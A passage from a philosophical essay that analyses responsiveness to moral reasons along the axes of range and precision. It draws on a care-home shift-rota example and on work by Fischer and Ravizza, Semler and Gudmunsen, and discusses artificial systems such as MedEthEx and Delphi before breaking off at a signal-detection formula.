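# Degrees of Responsiveness to Moral Reasons: Range, Precision and the Threshold for Moral Agency

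## What it is to respond to a moral reason

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons and to adjust one's decisions and conduct to them. Philosophers of free will and moral responsibility developed the idea partly to explain why people blame a driver who speeds past a school but not a landslide that blocks the road. The driver had the capacity to recognise that children cross there and to slow down because of it. Many writers treat the capacity to respond to moral reasons as a condition of moral agency, that is, of being a source of actions that can be right or wrong. It now figures in arguments about the moral standing of children, people with some mental disorders, companies and AI systems.

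The capacity to respond to moral reasons comes in degrees. A ten-year-old may know that promises bind and still miss that a joke has humiliated a classmate. The child's shortcoming is in range, the breadth of kinds of moral reason, and of situations, to which an agent can respond. An adult may notice every grievance in an office but misjudge how serious each one is. That adult lacks precision, which is how closely an agent's responses match which reasons within its range are present, how much they weigh and whether they are defeated. Both notions depend on what a moral reason is and what counts as responding to one.

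### Reasons, moral reasons and moral agents

A normative reason is usually defined, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, as a consideration that counts in favour of an action. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) adopts this definition and adds that a moral reason counts morally in favour. The term also covers considerations that count against an action. Ice on the road is a reason to slow down whether or not the driver has seen it, so a reason in this sense is different from a motive. Responsiveness concerns the link between the fact that the road is icy and what the driver does.

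A manager at a care home must put one of four people on Friday's night shift. Ana has a sick child. The manager promised Ben last month that he could have this Friday off. Chloe has worked more nights than anyone else this quarter. Dan got out of his last night shift by inventing a funeral. Each of these facts is a moral reason for or against giving a particular person the shift. It also matters to the manager that Ben's overtime rate is the highest and that Chloe will complain the loudest, but these facts are not moral reasons.

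Gudmunsen (2023), in the Leeds doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, distinguishes moral reasons from others by saying that they typically concern the interests of others and are best described with words such as "right", "wrong" and "permissible". Someone who helps another person out of concern responds to a moral reason, but someone who helps because the other person is annoying and will not stop asking does not. So the manager who spares Ana because of the child and the manager who spares her to end the phone calls are responding to different things, even though they produce the same rota.

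Gudmunsen also wants the definition to be neutral about which moral theory is true, and so counts a consideration as moral if it plays a role in some plausible theory. The promise to Ben would still fall within the moral domain even if only pleasure and pain turned out to matter. A group of people might believe that coin flips ought to settle moral questions, and Gudmunsen concedes having no fully satisfying rule for excluding coin flips, beyond the common intuition that such a theory is implausible. Accepting this weakness seems reasonable, since otherwise nobody could assess an agent's responsiveness until moral philosophers had finished their work. But it makes the boundaries of the domain vague, so any measure of how much of the domain an agent covers will be vague too.

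"Moral agent" is a less settled term. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis, Semler (2025) reviews definitions of moral agents as those whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, those who act competently in moral matters, or those who are open to praise and blame, and observes that an agent can have some of these features without the others. Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action" and distinguishes two kinds. A deontic moral agent is one whose actions can be right or wrong. A responsible moral agent is also accountable, so that others can fittingly blame it for the wrongs it commits. For example, if someone coerces Kanav into stealing a colleague's dog, Kanav has done something wrong but may not be to blame. Semler argues that some agents can do wrong but can never be accountable for it.

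Semler, Gudmunsen and the philosopher Christian List differ on where responsiveness belongs in this scheme. In Semler's thesis, deontic agency requires only intentional action and the possession of moral concepts, while responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding are required at the higher level. Gudmunsen holds that every kind of moral agent must have adequate responsiveness and the capacity to be responsible. List, on Gudmunsen's reading, requires only responsiveness. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because Semler also holds that an agent with moral concepts can act for moral reasons, and an agent that can do that is already responsive to some extent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much responsiveness each kind of agency requires, a question that only makes sense if responsiveness comes in degrees.

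### Having the capacity and using it

Moral agency requires a capacity to respond to moral reasons, which agents do not always use. Gudmunsen gives two cases. In one, a wily agent has the capacity but refuses to respond to any moral reasons. It would be odd if this ended its moral agency, since anyone could then opt out. In the other, physical constraint or coercion stops an agent from acting on reasons that it could otherwise act on, and it too remains a moral agent. The manager who sees Ana's situation clearly and gives her the shift out of spite still has the capacity, as does the manager whose director dictates the rota. Gudmunsen calls moral agency a resilient status, one that persists through ordinary changes in what an agent thinks and does. Dementia, a coma or brain damage can take it away because they alter the capacity itself.

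On Gudmunsen's rough account, a capacity is a process that can produce an effect unless something prevents it. One failure is therefore weak evidence that the capacity is missing.

One success is weak evidence that the capacity is there. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys solely so that other children will play with him. His conduct fits the moral norm, but if refusing to share brought him more playtime, he would refuse. He follows a proxy, a non-moral consideration that usually coincides with a moral reason, instead of the moral reason itself. The manager may do the same. Suppose she has been giving Chloe lighter weeks after heavy ones, which looks like fairness, but has really been responding to how much Chloe complains. Last month's rota would fit both explanations, so one has to ask what she would have done if Chloe had worked the same nights without complaining.

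### Receptivity, reactivity and the test by varied reasons

The most influential account of reasons-responsiveness centres on that question about what would have happened. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* that went online in 2012, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) tie responsibility to what they call guidance control. An agent has guidance control of an action when the action comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" here just means the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

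In this account, responsiveness has two parts. Receptivity is recognising that a reason exists and how strong it is. Reactivity is choosing and acting in line with a reason one has recognised. A manager who never notices that Chloe is overworked fails in receptivity, while one who sees her overwork as a reason not to give her the shift, but does so anyway week after week, fails in reactivity.

To test for receptivity and reactivity, we hold fixed the process that actually produced the action and imagine that the reasons had been different. We then ask which of the new reasons the agent would recognise and which would change what the agent does. In the rota example, we might suppose that Ana's child has recovered or is in hospital, or that the manager never made Ben a promise. The manager is receptive if her list of considerations changes accordingly, and reactive if the name on Friday's shift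 changes too.

Recognizing one reason correctly does not make someone responsive to reasons. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, adapt an example from Fischer and Ravizza in which Eric sees that a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but would see no such reason in a price of $1,001, $1,002 or $5,000. Eric has not understood why the $1,000 price was a reason. The same is true of a manager who would excuse a parent for a child's mild fever but not for a child's emergency surgery. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require recognition to form a pattern that an outsider who knew the agent's values and beliefs could understand. For reactivity, they require only one possible scenario in which the agent acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

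Coates and Swenson apply the test to two friends who fail to make a promised airport pick-up. Marcia is depressed and could not get herself off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Marcia admits that she had sufficient reason to come, and that she has been failing her other friends in the same way, so her recognition of reasons forms a pattern. To test her reactivity, they hold fixed her practical reasoning, including her depression. They think this process would get her out of the flat if a credible caller offered her $1,000,000 to leave for an hour, or if the building were on fire. Both friends therefore pass, yet Thomas seems more to blame. To explain this, Coates and Swenson propose that reactivity has degrees, which depend on how far circumstances would have to differ from the actual ones before the agent responded.

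The million dollars and the fire in the example are both reasons of self-interest. The definition that Coates and Swenson quote requires that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral, but for reactivity it mentions only a sufficient reason to do otherwise. A person could satisfy this wording by recognising moral reasons while reacting only to money and danger. That may be acceptable in a theory of when people are responsible for what they do, but a test of whether an agent responds to moral reasons should vary those reasons and keep the self-interested ones fixed.

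The account tests the process rather than the person because of a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous in 1969. In a version of it, a neurosurgeon has secretly fitted the manager with a device that would make her choose Ana if she were ever about to choose anyone else. She chooses Ana for her own bad reasons, and the device does nothing. Many people judge her responsible, although she could not have chosen differently. If the reasons were different, say because Ana's child was in hospital, the manager with her device would still pick Ana. Tested as a whole, she therefore looks wholly unresponsive, but the deliberation that actually took place may turn out to respond quite well when tested on its own. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) states that the account requires the actual process leading to the action to be suitably responsive to the agent's reasons,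 and does not require that the agent be able to do something different.

Others, including Michael McKenna, prefer to test the whole agent. They argue that people recognise and act on reasons, while a process inside a person does neither. It is also hard in practice to say when two episodes involve the same process, as Marcia's case shows. If the process is "depressed practical reasoning", she must be depressed in all the imagined scenarios. If it is just "practical reasoning", the scenarios may include days when she is well, and she will look far more reactive. Those who test the agent need another way of handling Frankfurt's device, such as leaving it out of the imagined scenarios. For measuring degrees, the choice between the two tests often matters little, since both show which changes in the reasons would have changed the outcome. It does matter in cases of illness or outside interference,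 where one has to decide whether the obstacle is part of what one is testing.

### Semler's three components

Receptivity covers at least two achievements, which Semler separates. The first of Semler's three components of responsiveness is sensitivity to morally relevant features, such as the fact that someone is in pain. It does not matter whether the agent learns of the pain by seeing it, hearing a cry, thinking about a case in the abstract or being told. The second component is recognising such features as reasons. Aleks can walk home by a short path on which he will injure a bystander or by a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. Aleks shows sensitivity if he can tell that the injury is morally salient, and he recognises it as a reason if he counts it against taking the short path.

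A person can fail to notice morally relevant facts while still understanding that such facts count as reasons, and the reverse is also possible. Semler mentions a person who knows that causing pain counts against an action but has trouble reading pain in faces. A manager who can list everyone's hardships but does not see that they bear on the rota has the opposite problem. Either failure can lead to a bad rota, but more information would help only the first person.

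The third component is control over one's decision-making, which means the agent must be able to change its decisions and actions in response to the reasons it recognises. In Semler's example, an agent who has to divide money between two people would divide it differently if she learned what each meant to spend it on, or that one had stolen from the other. The first two components roughly make up receptivity, and the third is roughly reactivity. The match is imperfect because Semler treats weighing competing reasons as part of control, whereas receptivity as defined above includes seeing how strong a reason is. Semler argues that none of the three components requires consciousness, but others dispute this.

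Semler's name for the third component, "regulative control", is easily misunderstood because Fischer and Ravizza use the same phrase for the power to do otherwise than one does. They introduced it to say that responsibility does not require that power. Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self Expression*, describes an agent who has guidance control but not regulative control, and the manager with the device in her head is such an agent. She has no alternative to choosing Ana, but her own deliberation may still be sensitive to reasons. Semler uses the phrase to mean that the agent would act differently if different reasons were salient. This is a claim about other circumstances, so it can be true of the manager's deliberation even though the device removes every alternative in her actual circumstances. The thesis also cites Fischer and Ravizza for regulative control as the kind that grounds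 responsibility, but they give that role to guidance control. Calling the third component "reactivity" avoids confusion with their term.

Gudmunsen requires little reflection for an agent to recognize a moral reason. Gudmunsen describes a person who cannot speak and who responds successfully to moral reasons entirely from sympathetic emotion, or from an unreflective but refined habit of mimicking others. Gudmunsen counts this as responsiveness even if the person has no conceptual grasp of the reasons. The case is harder on Semler's account, because the second component requires the agent to treat a consideration as a reason, and it is unclear whether a refined mimic does so. Varying the reasons cannot settle this disagreement if the mimic's conduct changes as it should in every case. It can show how good the mimicry is, and mimicry as refined as Gudmunsen has in mind would be rare.

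### Range and precision

Imagine two managers at the care home. The first is scrupulous about promises but considers nothing else. She remembers exactly what she said to Ben and gives him his Friday off, but considers herself free to roster him if he tells her he no longer needs it. She ignores Ana's child and Chloe's run of nights. The second manager considers all four facts, but crudely. She excuses a parent whose child has a cough as fully as one whose child needs an operation, gives Ben his Friday off even after he releases her from the promise, and puts Dan on nights until Christmas for one lie.

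The first manager has a narrow range but high precision within it, while the second has a wide range but low precision. Neither is obviously more responsive to moral reasons than the other, and a single score would hide what is wrong with each. An agent's profile is its range and precision taken together.

Range covers both the variety of moral reasons an agent can respond to and the variety of situations in which it can respond to them. The reasons in the rota case are need, promises, fairness and honesty, and there are many others elsewhere. A manager may see at once that the night shifts are unfair but never see that the pay is, although the reason is of the same kind. One can use Fischer and Ravizza's test to probe range by changing the kind of reason, or moving the same reason to a new setting, and checking whether the agent responds at all.

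To test precision, we keep to a single kind of reason and change its details. We can remove the sick child from the case to check whether Ana's exemption disappears when the reason for it does. If the child has an operation instead of a cough, the reason is weightier and the response should be stronger. We can also add a defeater, a fact that cancels or weakens a reason. If Ben obtained the promise by claiming that his sister was getting married on Friday, and he has no sister, the promise loses much or all of its force, and a precise manager stops treating it as binding.

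Both axes apply to each half of responsiveness, as the rota shows.

| | Receptivity | Reactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Which kinds of fact the manager sees as counting: illness, promises, past burdens, lies | Which of the kinds she recognises ever change the rota |
| Precision | Whether her view of how much each fact counts follows the fact itself | Whether the rota changes when her view of the reasons does, and in proportion |

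An agent can do well in one cell and badly in another. A manager may recognise all four kinds of reason but act on only two, because she is afraid of Chloe and dislikes Dan. Her range is then wider in receptivity than in reactivity. An agent's range cannot be wider in reactivity than in receptivity, because reactivity means acting on a reason one has recognised. If she seems to act on more kinds of reason than she recognises, she is probably responding to a proxy. Precision can fail in either receptivity or reactivity. A manager who takes every cough for pneumonia and then arranges the rota exactly as pneumonia would warrant is imprecise in receptivity but precise in reactivity. Someone who saw only her rotas could not easily tell her apart from a manager who judges illness correctly but overreacts to it.

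Gudmunsen supposes that an agent able to respond to one moral reason can presumably respond to many, and attributes the same view to Fischer and Ravizza. This is plausible for healthy adults, who learn about promises, fairness and need together, but it is a generalisation about how such capacities usually develop and does not follow from the idea of responding to a reason. If it held without exception, range would be nearly all or nothing rather than a matter of degree. But Gudmunsen allows for a hypothetical agent that can respond to only one moral reason or a very limited set, and denies that it would be adequately responsive.

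The terms "range" and "precision" organize distinctions that the literature already draws, mostly under other names. "Range" is close to Gudmunsen's own usage. The thesis defines adequate responsiveness as the capacity to respond to a sufficient range of moral reasons, and takes rough equivalence to typical humans as the least controversial standard. It has no corresponding term for precision, but it discusses failures of precision through an imaginary "Moral Decision Machine", which handles each new situation by finding a matching case in a vast record of human decisions and doing what the human did. In a hostage negotiation, the machine might first copy a cautious negotiator and then, once the situation had changed, copy one who wants to storm the building. It would also repeat the mistakes of the humans it copied. Gudmunsen replies that inconsistency and occasional incompetence do not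 make the machine inadequately responsive, any more than occasional incompetence makes a human so. In effect, this means an agent can respond to a wide range of moral reasons despite some imprecision.

Coates and Swenson come closer to having both axes. They hold that an agent's responsibility can vary with how sensitive she is to a domain of reasons, which resembles range, and with how closely that sensitivity fits an intelligible pattern, which resembles precision. But they apply this pair only to the recognition of reasons. They grade reactivity separately, by the distance to the nearest scenario in which the agent would respond.

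A pattern of response can be intelligible and still be mistaken. Suppose a manager always gives the family troubles of temporary staff half the weight she gives everyone else's. Any colleague who knew her values could understand and predict her decisions. But if a temporary worker's sick child matters as much as anyone else's, she is imprecise. Judging her precision requires a view about how much the child's illness matters, and people who agree on all the facts of the rota may disagree about that.

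## Range: which moral reasons an agent can detect and act on

Measuring range also requires a view about morality, because we must say what kinds of moral reason there are before we can ask how many an agent can respond to. Part of this difficulty goes away if we distinguish kinds of reason from kinds of situation, and both from the channels through which an agent gets information.

### Kinds of reason, kinds of situation and channels of information

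Suppose the manager of the care home recognizes four kinds of moral reason in the Friday rota: need, promises, fairness and honesty. In the annual pay round and in dealing with residents' families, she recognizes only promises. Her deputy responds only to need and promises, but does so in all three settings. Each of them covers six of the twelve combinations of reason and setting, but their shortcomings differ. The manager might improve as soon as someone pointed out that pay can be unfair in the way a rota can, while the deputy would first have to learn that fairness matters.

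An agent can know that a moral reason exists yet respond to it in only a few situations. Semler describes a chatbot that sorts norms on request, labelling promise-breaking "moral" and a left-handed handshake "conventional". If the chatbot cannot detect the same features during a conversation, it has moral concepts but is not sensitive to ethical considerations. Semler therefore holds that Gemini, Google's system for handling text, images and sound, would have to notice morally salient information during any task. For example, it should recognise a request for code to hack a website as a moral matter as well as a programming one. The system must do this consistently while in use, but idle periods do not count against it, just as sleep does not count against a human.

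Some settings present a much wider variety of situations than others. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) points out that "do not harm others" translates easily into collision avoidance for a machine that hurts people by running into them at speed. By contrast, a social robot in a classroom could cause harm in a potentially infinite number of ways and might not detect most of them. Situations also differ in who is affected. Peter Singer argued in 1981, as cited in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), that reason gradually extends moral concern from kin to all sentient beings. This mostly widens the range of situations, because need already counted as a reason and comes to count for strangers and animals too.

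Channels are the routes by which facts reach an agent, such as sight, hearing or text. Semler argues that they are not part of range, so a language model that works only with text does not necessarily have a narrow range. Visually impaired people miss visual cues that a situation is morally salient, yet they are still sensitive to ethical considerations, and it would be unreasonable to demand that any agent respond to inputs it cannot access. A blind manager does not see that Ana has been crying, but if she hears it in Ana's voice or a colleague mentions it, she can respond as well as a sighted manager would.

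A fair test of range therefore presents the relevant fact in ordinary terms, through a channel the agent has. A manager who hears that Ana has been crying still has to work out that this may bear on the rota. If she hears instead that Ana has a strong claim of need, someone has already worked that out for her, so her response is much weaker evidence of her range.

Missing channels still matter in practice. A care home would have good reason not to leave a text-only system in charge of a ward at night, because there might be nobody to type in that a resident had fallen. But this objection concerns what the system would find out, and it might respond to every kind of moral reason that reached it.

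### The counting problem

The rota happens to involve need, promises, fairness and honesty, but this list of moral reasons has no special authority. The British philosopher W. D. Ross made the best-known attempt at a principled list. He proposed seven prima facie duties: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation (making amends for wrongs), gratitude (repaying those who have benefited us), justice (matching happiness to merit), beneficence (promoting the good of others), self-improvement, and non-maleficence (not harming others). 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) explains that these duties always have some moral weight, but none of them always takes priority over the others.

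If agents were scored out of seven on Ross's list, an agent's score could change without any change in the agent, because Ross later emphasised only five duties and folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, he claimed neither completeness nor finality for the list. He also traced the duty not to lie to an implicit promise that people make when they enter into conversation, which would make promises and honesty one kind of reason. A manager who responds to both and to nothing else covers two of the four kinds in the rota as first described, but only one of three if promises and honesty are merged.

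Utilitarians recognise one basic kind of moral reason, that an action would produce more good or less. Ross thought this account incomplete. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), one can read him as holding that nothing more fundamental explains why a person has reason to buy a gift for someone who has done them a good turn. He made a similar point about promises. If he could do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to regard keeping the promise as his duty. Yet if only the amount of good mattered, he would have no more reason to keep the promise than to help the other person.

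The same case can arise in the rota if giving Friday off to Ben would do exactly as much good as giving it to Ana, after allowing for Ben's disappointment and any loss of trust. A manager who follows Ross would give Ben the day off, while a utilitarian manager would have no reason to prefer either person.

It is unclear whether the utilitarian's range is narrower. It seems to be on Gudmunsen's theory-neutral definition, which counts the bare promise as a moral reason, because she does not respond to it. But if utilitarianism is true, this definition gives her a narrower range even though she is right to disregard the bare promise.

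It is probably better to count the facts an agent responds to, whatever moral theory the agent would use to explain them, provided that the explanation is moral and the agent is not following a proxy. Ross and the utilitarian can agree that the rota case involves a sick child, a promise, a run of nights and a lie. Except in the special case of equal good, removing the promise will often change the utilitarian's decisions, because Ben would then be less disappointed. She treats Ross's several kinds of reason as several ways in which people's lives can go better or worse.

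Particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that there is a fixed list of moral reasons, because the same fact can favor an action in one context and count against it, or be irrelevant, in another. They can still say that one manager notices more of what matters than another in a given set of cases. But they have less reason to expect that an agent that has handled every item on a list will handle the next case.

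*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which concerns AI systems that advise people on moral questions, tries to accommodate particularism while keeping a fixed list of values. It accepts that precepts such as "Do not lie" vary with context, and proposes that these systems rely on a fixed set of abstract values, such as loyalty. One could then measure range by counting values. But it also recognises that different abstract values may guide different cultures, which again raises the question of whose list to use.

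People who hold different moral theories can therefore compare agents' ranges only in part. However we sort the facts into kinds, one agent has a wider range than another if it responds to every relevant fact that the other does, and to more facts in the same cases. If each agent responds to something that the other misses, which one has the wider range may depend on the list of kinds we use.

### Weighting the kinds

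A simple count also gives a manager who ignores need the same score as one who ignores honesty. Weights can correct this. For illustration, let need have a weight of 4, fairness 3, promises 2 and honesty 1. An agent's weighted range is the total weight of the kinds it responds to, divided by the total weight of all the kinds, here 10. A manager who tracks need and promises and one who tracks promises and honesty both cover half the kinds, but the first has a weighted range of 6/10 and the second 3/10.

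We can calculate the sum separately for receptivity and reactivity. A manager who recognises all four kinds of reason but acts only on need and promises scores 10/10 for receptivity and 6/10 for reactivity.

Weights also reduce the problem of splitting kinds. Suppose someone divides need into illness, family emergencies and money problems. There are now six kinds of reason, and the manager who tracks need and promises covers four of them, so her share of the kinds rises from a half to two thirds. If we divide need's old weight of 4 among the three new kinds, her share of the weight stays at 6/10.

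Finding a basis for the weights is much harder. A single weight for need can only be an average that depends on which cases we include, since a child's operation outweighs a minor promise, but a solemn promise may outweigh a child's cold. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Ross denied there is any algorithm for weighing duties, so he would presumably have rejected a fixed scale. A utilitarian could estimate how much good is usually at stake in each kind of case, but non-utilitarians would have little reason to accept the resulting weights.

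Another option is to ask people. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) crowd-sourced a list of features that people consider morally relevant, to make the choice less arbitrary than picking a moral theory and programming it in. A survey could also collect weights, but it would record what people believe is important, and most people can be wrong about that.

The workers and residents affected by a staff rota seem better placed to set the weights than a random sample of the public. A care home could reasonably ask them to agree on a scale for its own use. This would justify using those weights in that home, but not as a general measure of anyone's range.

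Many comparisons can be made without a full set of weights. The manager who tracks need and promises scores higher than the one who tracks promises and honesty on any scale that gives need more weight than honesty, because promises add the same amount to both scores.

### Three narrow systems

Semler discusses three machines with narrow ranges. They differ in what they respond to, where they can respond and how they get their information.

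| System | Kinds of moral reason | Situations | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Arguably none | Cleaning a floor | Its own sensors |
| Autonomous vehicle | The physical safety of passengers and other people | Driving | Its own sensors |
| MedEthEx | Autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence | One type of medical dilemma | Estimates that a person enters |

The vacuum cleaner avoids bumping into people, and in that sense it detects a morally salient fact. But it avoids table legs in the same way, because it does not distinguish human beings from other objects. The autonomous vehicle is more selective because its designers built it to respond specifically to human safety, which it does despite classification errors that have sometimes led to deaths. It is not sensitive to injustice, inequality or violations of rights.

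MedEthEx, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in 2006, is an early example from medical ethics. A biomedical ethicist trained it on cases in which ethicists had clear intuitions about the correct action. For each case, the trainer entered the name of an action and an estimated intensity for each of the three duties. The system abstracted principles from these cases and refined its hypothesis about the correct action as it learned. Semler regards it as a successful proof of concept for a single type of dilemma, but stresses that it could not go into a hospital room and collect the morally salient information.

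Of the three systems, MedEthEx responds to the most kinds of reason. It covers two of Ross's seven duties, or two of the five on his shorter list, and its other duty, respect for autonomy, is not listed separately on either. But this count probably overstates its range. Its restricted inputs differ from blindness, because a blind doctor who hears that a patient is refusing treatment still has to notice that the refusal bears on the patient's autonomy, whereas MedEthEx receives an estimate for autonomy from a person who has already noticed this. MedEthEx itself weighs the duties, which has more to do with precision than with range. The vehicle responds to fewer kinds of reason, but it has to find the relevant facts itself.

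### Fixed rules and open-ended reasons

People drew up the list of considerations for each of these systems in advance. In 2024 the philosopher Joris Graff argued that fixed rules can never cover everything, because they refer to a limited number of considerations, while the variety of considerations that can matter morally is open-ended. A decision may depend on one that nobody anticipated. A longer list could widen a system's range, but an agent that only follows the rules would still miss the moral reasons outside them.

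For example, rota software might have rules for need, promises, past burdens and lies. Chloe tells the manager that her violent former husband visits his mother, a resident, on Friday nights. This is an excellent reason not to give Chloe the Friday night shift, but the software has no field for it. Someone could enter it under "need", but only after recognising that it belongs there.

A more general rule, such as "Do not harm others", covers Chloe's case and countless others that nobody has listed, but it leaves more to whoever applies it. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that applying any moral rule seems to depend on context, and that one can always find interpretations of a rule that we would consider morally repugnant. For instance, anyone following a rule to promote the greatest happiness has to decide what happiness is. If Wittgenstein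 was right, this problem affects all rules, so more precise wording will not remove it. To apply the rule against harm in Chloe's case, an agent would have to recognize that the Friday visits put her in danger, and recognizing such things is a large part of having a wide range.

Graff allows that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted domains. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* similarly recommends its method for constrained domains where the morally relevant features of acts are clear. This concession is sensible, but somebody still has to notice when a case no longer belongs to the domain. Chloe's news turns a question about sharing out night shifts into one about safety at work, and software that cannot detect this will go on balancing the shifts. A system with a narrow range can be useful and safe, but it needs people with a wider range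 around it.

The argument about fixed rules has less force against systems that learn from examples. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes one such system, Delphi, which makes moral judgements. Its developers gave a learning algorithm many examples and left it to learn whatever rules were implicit in them, instead of choosing principles and programming them in. Such a system might respond correctly to Chloe's news without any rule that mentions former husbands, if the news was similar enough to other cases of danger.

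Semler summarises a separate argument by Graff against learned systems. Human beings share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, a common background of practical understanding and experience. AI systems lack this background, so in novel situations they might miss the morally relevant features or weigh them in unexpected ways. Delphi offers some support for this worry. Semler reports that it did better on moral benchmarks than language models without special moral training, but was still prone to bias and inconsistency and lacked contextual flexibility.

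It can be hard to tell whether a learned response is a mistake. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) compared two artificial agents facing conflicting moral obligations when one person was drowning and others were on a bridge. One agent had learned from a moral judge which obligation took priority, and went straight to the rescue. The other had learned to maximise its expected return, and waited for the bridge to clear because it had in effect learned how long the person would take to drown. The paper treats this as overfitting, since the drowning time was specific to that environment and the judge did not know it. But a lifeguard who knew there was time to meet both obligations might also wait. The drowning time was relevant in that environment, but the same habit would be dangerous where people drown faster.

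Graff's worry about novel situations is reasonable, but it does not establish that a learned system must have a narrow range, and humans also misjudge what matters in unfamiliar surroundings. Semler denies that there is such a strong barrier in principle, and claims only that AI systems at the time of writing lacked the necessary sensitivity. The range of a learned system therefore has to be determined largely by testing. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) cites a 2024 finding by Mittelstädt and colleagues that Claude, Copilot and You.com's assistant outperformed human participants in proposing socially appropriate behaviour on situational-judgement tests. But whoever writes a test scenario has usually chosen which facts to include. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* therefore prefers unfiltered, noisy scenarios, where the system has to pick out the morally relevant facts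 itself.

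## Precision: how closely responses follow the reasons

A precise agent can tell whether a moral reason is present, gives it the right weight, notices defeaters, and doesn't respond to irrelevant changes. An agent that can pick a moral reason out of a noisy scenario may still lack precision, because it gives the reason far too much weight or keeps acting on it after it has lapsed.

### The four parts of precision

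The manager of the care home can tell when a reason is present and when it is absent if she spares Ana the Friday night shift while Ana's child is ill and stops once the child has recovered. She may miss an illness that Ana mentions only in passing, or she may mistake tiredness for a sign of a family crisis and excuse someone who was out late at a party. The second error attracts less attention because whoever covers the shift will probably never learn that there was no crisis, whereas Ana will complain if the manager ignores her sick child.

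Semler holds that an agent recognises a moral reason only if she is aware that it carries some weight in moral evaluation. Precision also depends on how much weight she gives it. The least demanding test is whether the manager ranks the reasons correctly, so that an operation counts for more than a fever and a fever for more than a cough. She could pass this test and still get the proportions wrong. If she thinks an operation matters only slightly more than a cough, she will favour two colleagues with coughing children over one whose child is in surgery.

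A defeater, such as Ben's lie about his sister's wedding, removes the promise's force, while a reason that outweighs the promise leaves some of it in place. If Ana's child needs an operation and only Ben can cover for her, the manager may be right to break her promise to Ben, but she owes him an apology and perhaps the following Friday off. If Ben invented the wedding, she owes him neither. Ben works on Friday in both cases, so we cannot tell from the rota whether she has grasped the difference, though we might from how she treats him on Monday. A defeater can also be defeated. If the colleague who said that Ben has no sister had confused him with someone else, the promise regains its force, and a precise manager restores his day off.

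The manager should also reach the same decision whether Ana asks in person or by email, before or after lunch, with or without a compliment. Lazar calls this property robustness in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, and points out that tests for wrongful bias and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) measure it. It can be hard to tell which changes are irrelevant. If Ana is in tears, that may be a matter of presentation or evidence that the problem is worse than she admits. A manager who always ignored tears would be more robust but less able to detect need.

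Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, imagine a failure of robustness in which Tony recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except yours. Nothing about you explains the exception. If Tony met a thousand people, including you, he would recognise this reason in 999 cases, but his average would not show that one person has no protection from him. Measures of precision should therefore account for how errors are distributed among people as well as how many there are.

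Tony may be impossible. Todd and Tognazzini see considerable appeal in the idea that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type. If a friend admits that he should not have broken a promise to Jim, but claims that he cannot see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, the natural reply is that he can see it and is being obstinate, or that he never really saw it in Jim's case. On this view, a manager who overlooks only the troubles of temporary staff has the capacity to notice them but is failing to use it. That seems right for some managers, but others may have thought of temporary workers as interchangeable for so long that a reminder would do little, and it is hard to say what the capacity amounts to in their case. As Todd and Tognazzini acknowledge, the idea would not remove the problem they raise, because an agent might recognise every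 other type of reason but be blind to everybody's pain, which would be a fault of range.

### Accuracy and repeatability

In measurement science, "precision" has the narrower meaning of repeatability, while "accuracy" usually means closeness to the true value. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is precise in this sense but inaccurate. The precision axis covers both properties, because an agent's responses follow the reasons closely only if they are consistently close to what the reasons support.

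Suppose, for illustration, that Ana's claim deserves a weight of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Two managers each assess it on four occasions when the facts are exactly the same. One gives it a weight of 3 every time, and the other gives 3, 9, 3 and 9. A common way to score such errors is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared distances from the true value. It splits into two parts:

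mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between an agent's average judgement and the true value. Variance measures how widely the judgements scatter around that average. The steady manager has a bias of −3 and no variance, while the erratic manager has no bias and a variance of 9, so both have a mean squared error of 9.

Ana might still prefer the steady manager, because she could learn what to expect and could appeal against a consistent pattern. But the erratic manager's errors are easier to reduce, because errors in opposite directions cancel out when judgments are averaged. If four people with the same scatter judged the claim independently and the home averaged their judgments, the variance would fall from 9 to 2.25. Averaging would not reduce the steady manager's error, because four people who all gave a weight of 3 would still produce an average of 3.

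Lazar raises this issue for language models, which may answer the same question differently each time. If repeated answers converge on a clear result, one could still call the model incompetent because its single answers vary, or treat the combined result as its real answer. The choice should probably depend on how people use the model, since somebody who asks once and acts on the reply relies on a single answer, however good the combined result would have been.

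### Why hits alone mislead

A manager who excused everyone who asked would never turn away a parent with a sick child. If we counted only the cases in which she responded to a reason that was present, she would look perfect. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and which psychologists use to study perception, avoids this mistake by looking at two rates. The hit rate is the share of cases containing the reason in which the agent responds to it. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the reason in which the agent responds anyway. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

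d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

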